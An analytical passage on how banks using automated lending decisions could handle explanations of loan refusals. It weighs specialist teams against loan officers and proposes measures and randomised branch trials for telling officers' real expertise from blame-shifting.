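### Taking the officer out of the explanation

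A bank could also stop asking loan officers to explain refusals. It would send the reasons directly to the customer, and a small specialist team would answer questions. Officers would then have no need to invent reasons, and the specialists would get far more practice at explaining them. If 400 officers share 10,000 refusals a month, each explains 25. If only a fifth of those customers asked questions, each member of a 20-person team would explain 100. A team that small could also sit next to the model's developers.

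The bank would lose some chances to notice mistakes, because the officer may be the only person who knows that a customer's income comes from severance pay or a new contract. In 2016, Griggs objected when Britain's competition authority proposed that banks offer small firms an online tool to check their eligibility for a loan. Griggs accepted that such tools worked well with accurate information but expected many firms to enter the wrong figures. Most consumers have simpler finances than small firms, but some do not. The bank can keep officers to handle applications even if specialists explain the results.

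The specialists also need the power to correct a file, or quick access to someone who has it. Otherwise call-centre staff will have to explain decisions they cannot correct, as the loan officers did. A bank that mainly wants to cut branch jobs might not provide specialists at all, and could present the phrase "unstable financial situation" on a website as transparency. Mayer and colleagues point out that customers may soon use language models to interpret such output themselves, but a model given only that vague phrase would have to guess, as the officers did.

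A cheaper compromise is to give the customer the written reasons when the officer gets them. The officer can then hardly invent a new income threshold, because the customer can check it against the written reasons. Officers who are afraid of looking unnecessary may dislike this, but they can still put the reasons into plainer words and check the figures, which is the part of the job that requires knowledge of lending.

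### Telling expertise from blame-shifting

An officer who shifts blame can sound as fluent as one with interpretive expertise, so a bank has to assess more than how well the meeting went.

| Measure | If expertise is growing | If officers are shifting blame |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between spoken and recorded reasons | High, in the officer's own words | Low if they invent reasons, but high if they just read the page aloud |
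| Accuracy of flags | Well above the 2% expected by chance | Close to 2% |
| Predictions of the system's decisions | Improve with practice | Stay about the same |
| Repeat applications that succeed | Rise, and the borrowers repay | Stay low, or rise because someone has altered the data |

These measures work best together. If an officer's spoken reasons always match the record but their flags are no better than chance, they are probably repeating the recorded reasons without understanding them. If an officer predicts the system's decisions well but gives customers reasons that differ from the record, they may understand the system and be concealing what they know.

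If a bank approves 70% of applications, an officer who always predicts approval will be right 70% of the time. A test of officers' predictions should therefore contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals, mostly close to the cut-off. It should also include files with planted errors, because an officer could learn to predict every decision without noticing a bad one.

Officers raise too few flags to be judged on them quickly. With 400 officers and 400 flags a month, each officer raises about 12 a year. A skilled officer would expect three of these to be right, but someone guessing has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least one right. It makes more sense to compare branches, or to wait several years before judging individual officers.

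Successful repeat applications are the measure closest to what customers want. City A.M. reports that Griggs thought better conversations had led some refused firms to come back later and succeed. But customers who return are probably more determined than the rest, or were closer to approval to begin with. A bank could allow for this by introducing a new design in a random half of its branches and counting successful repeat applications per 100 refusals in both halves. If the number rises in the branches with the new design and the loans perform normally, the officers are probably giving useful advice. If it rises but more of the loans default, the bank should check whether officers have been editing the figures.
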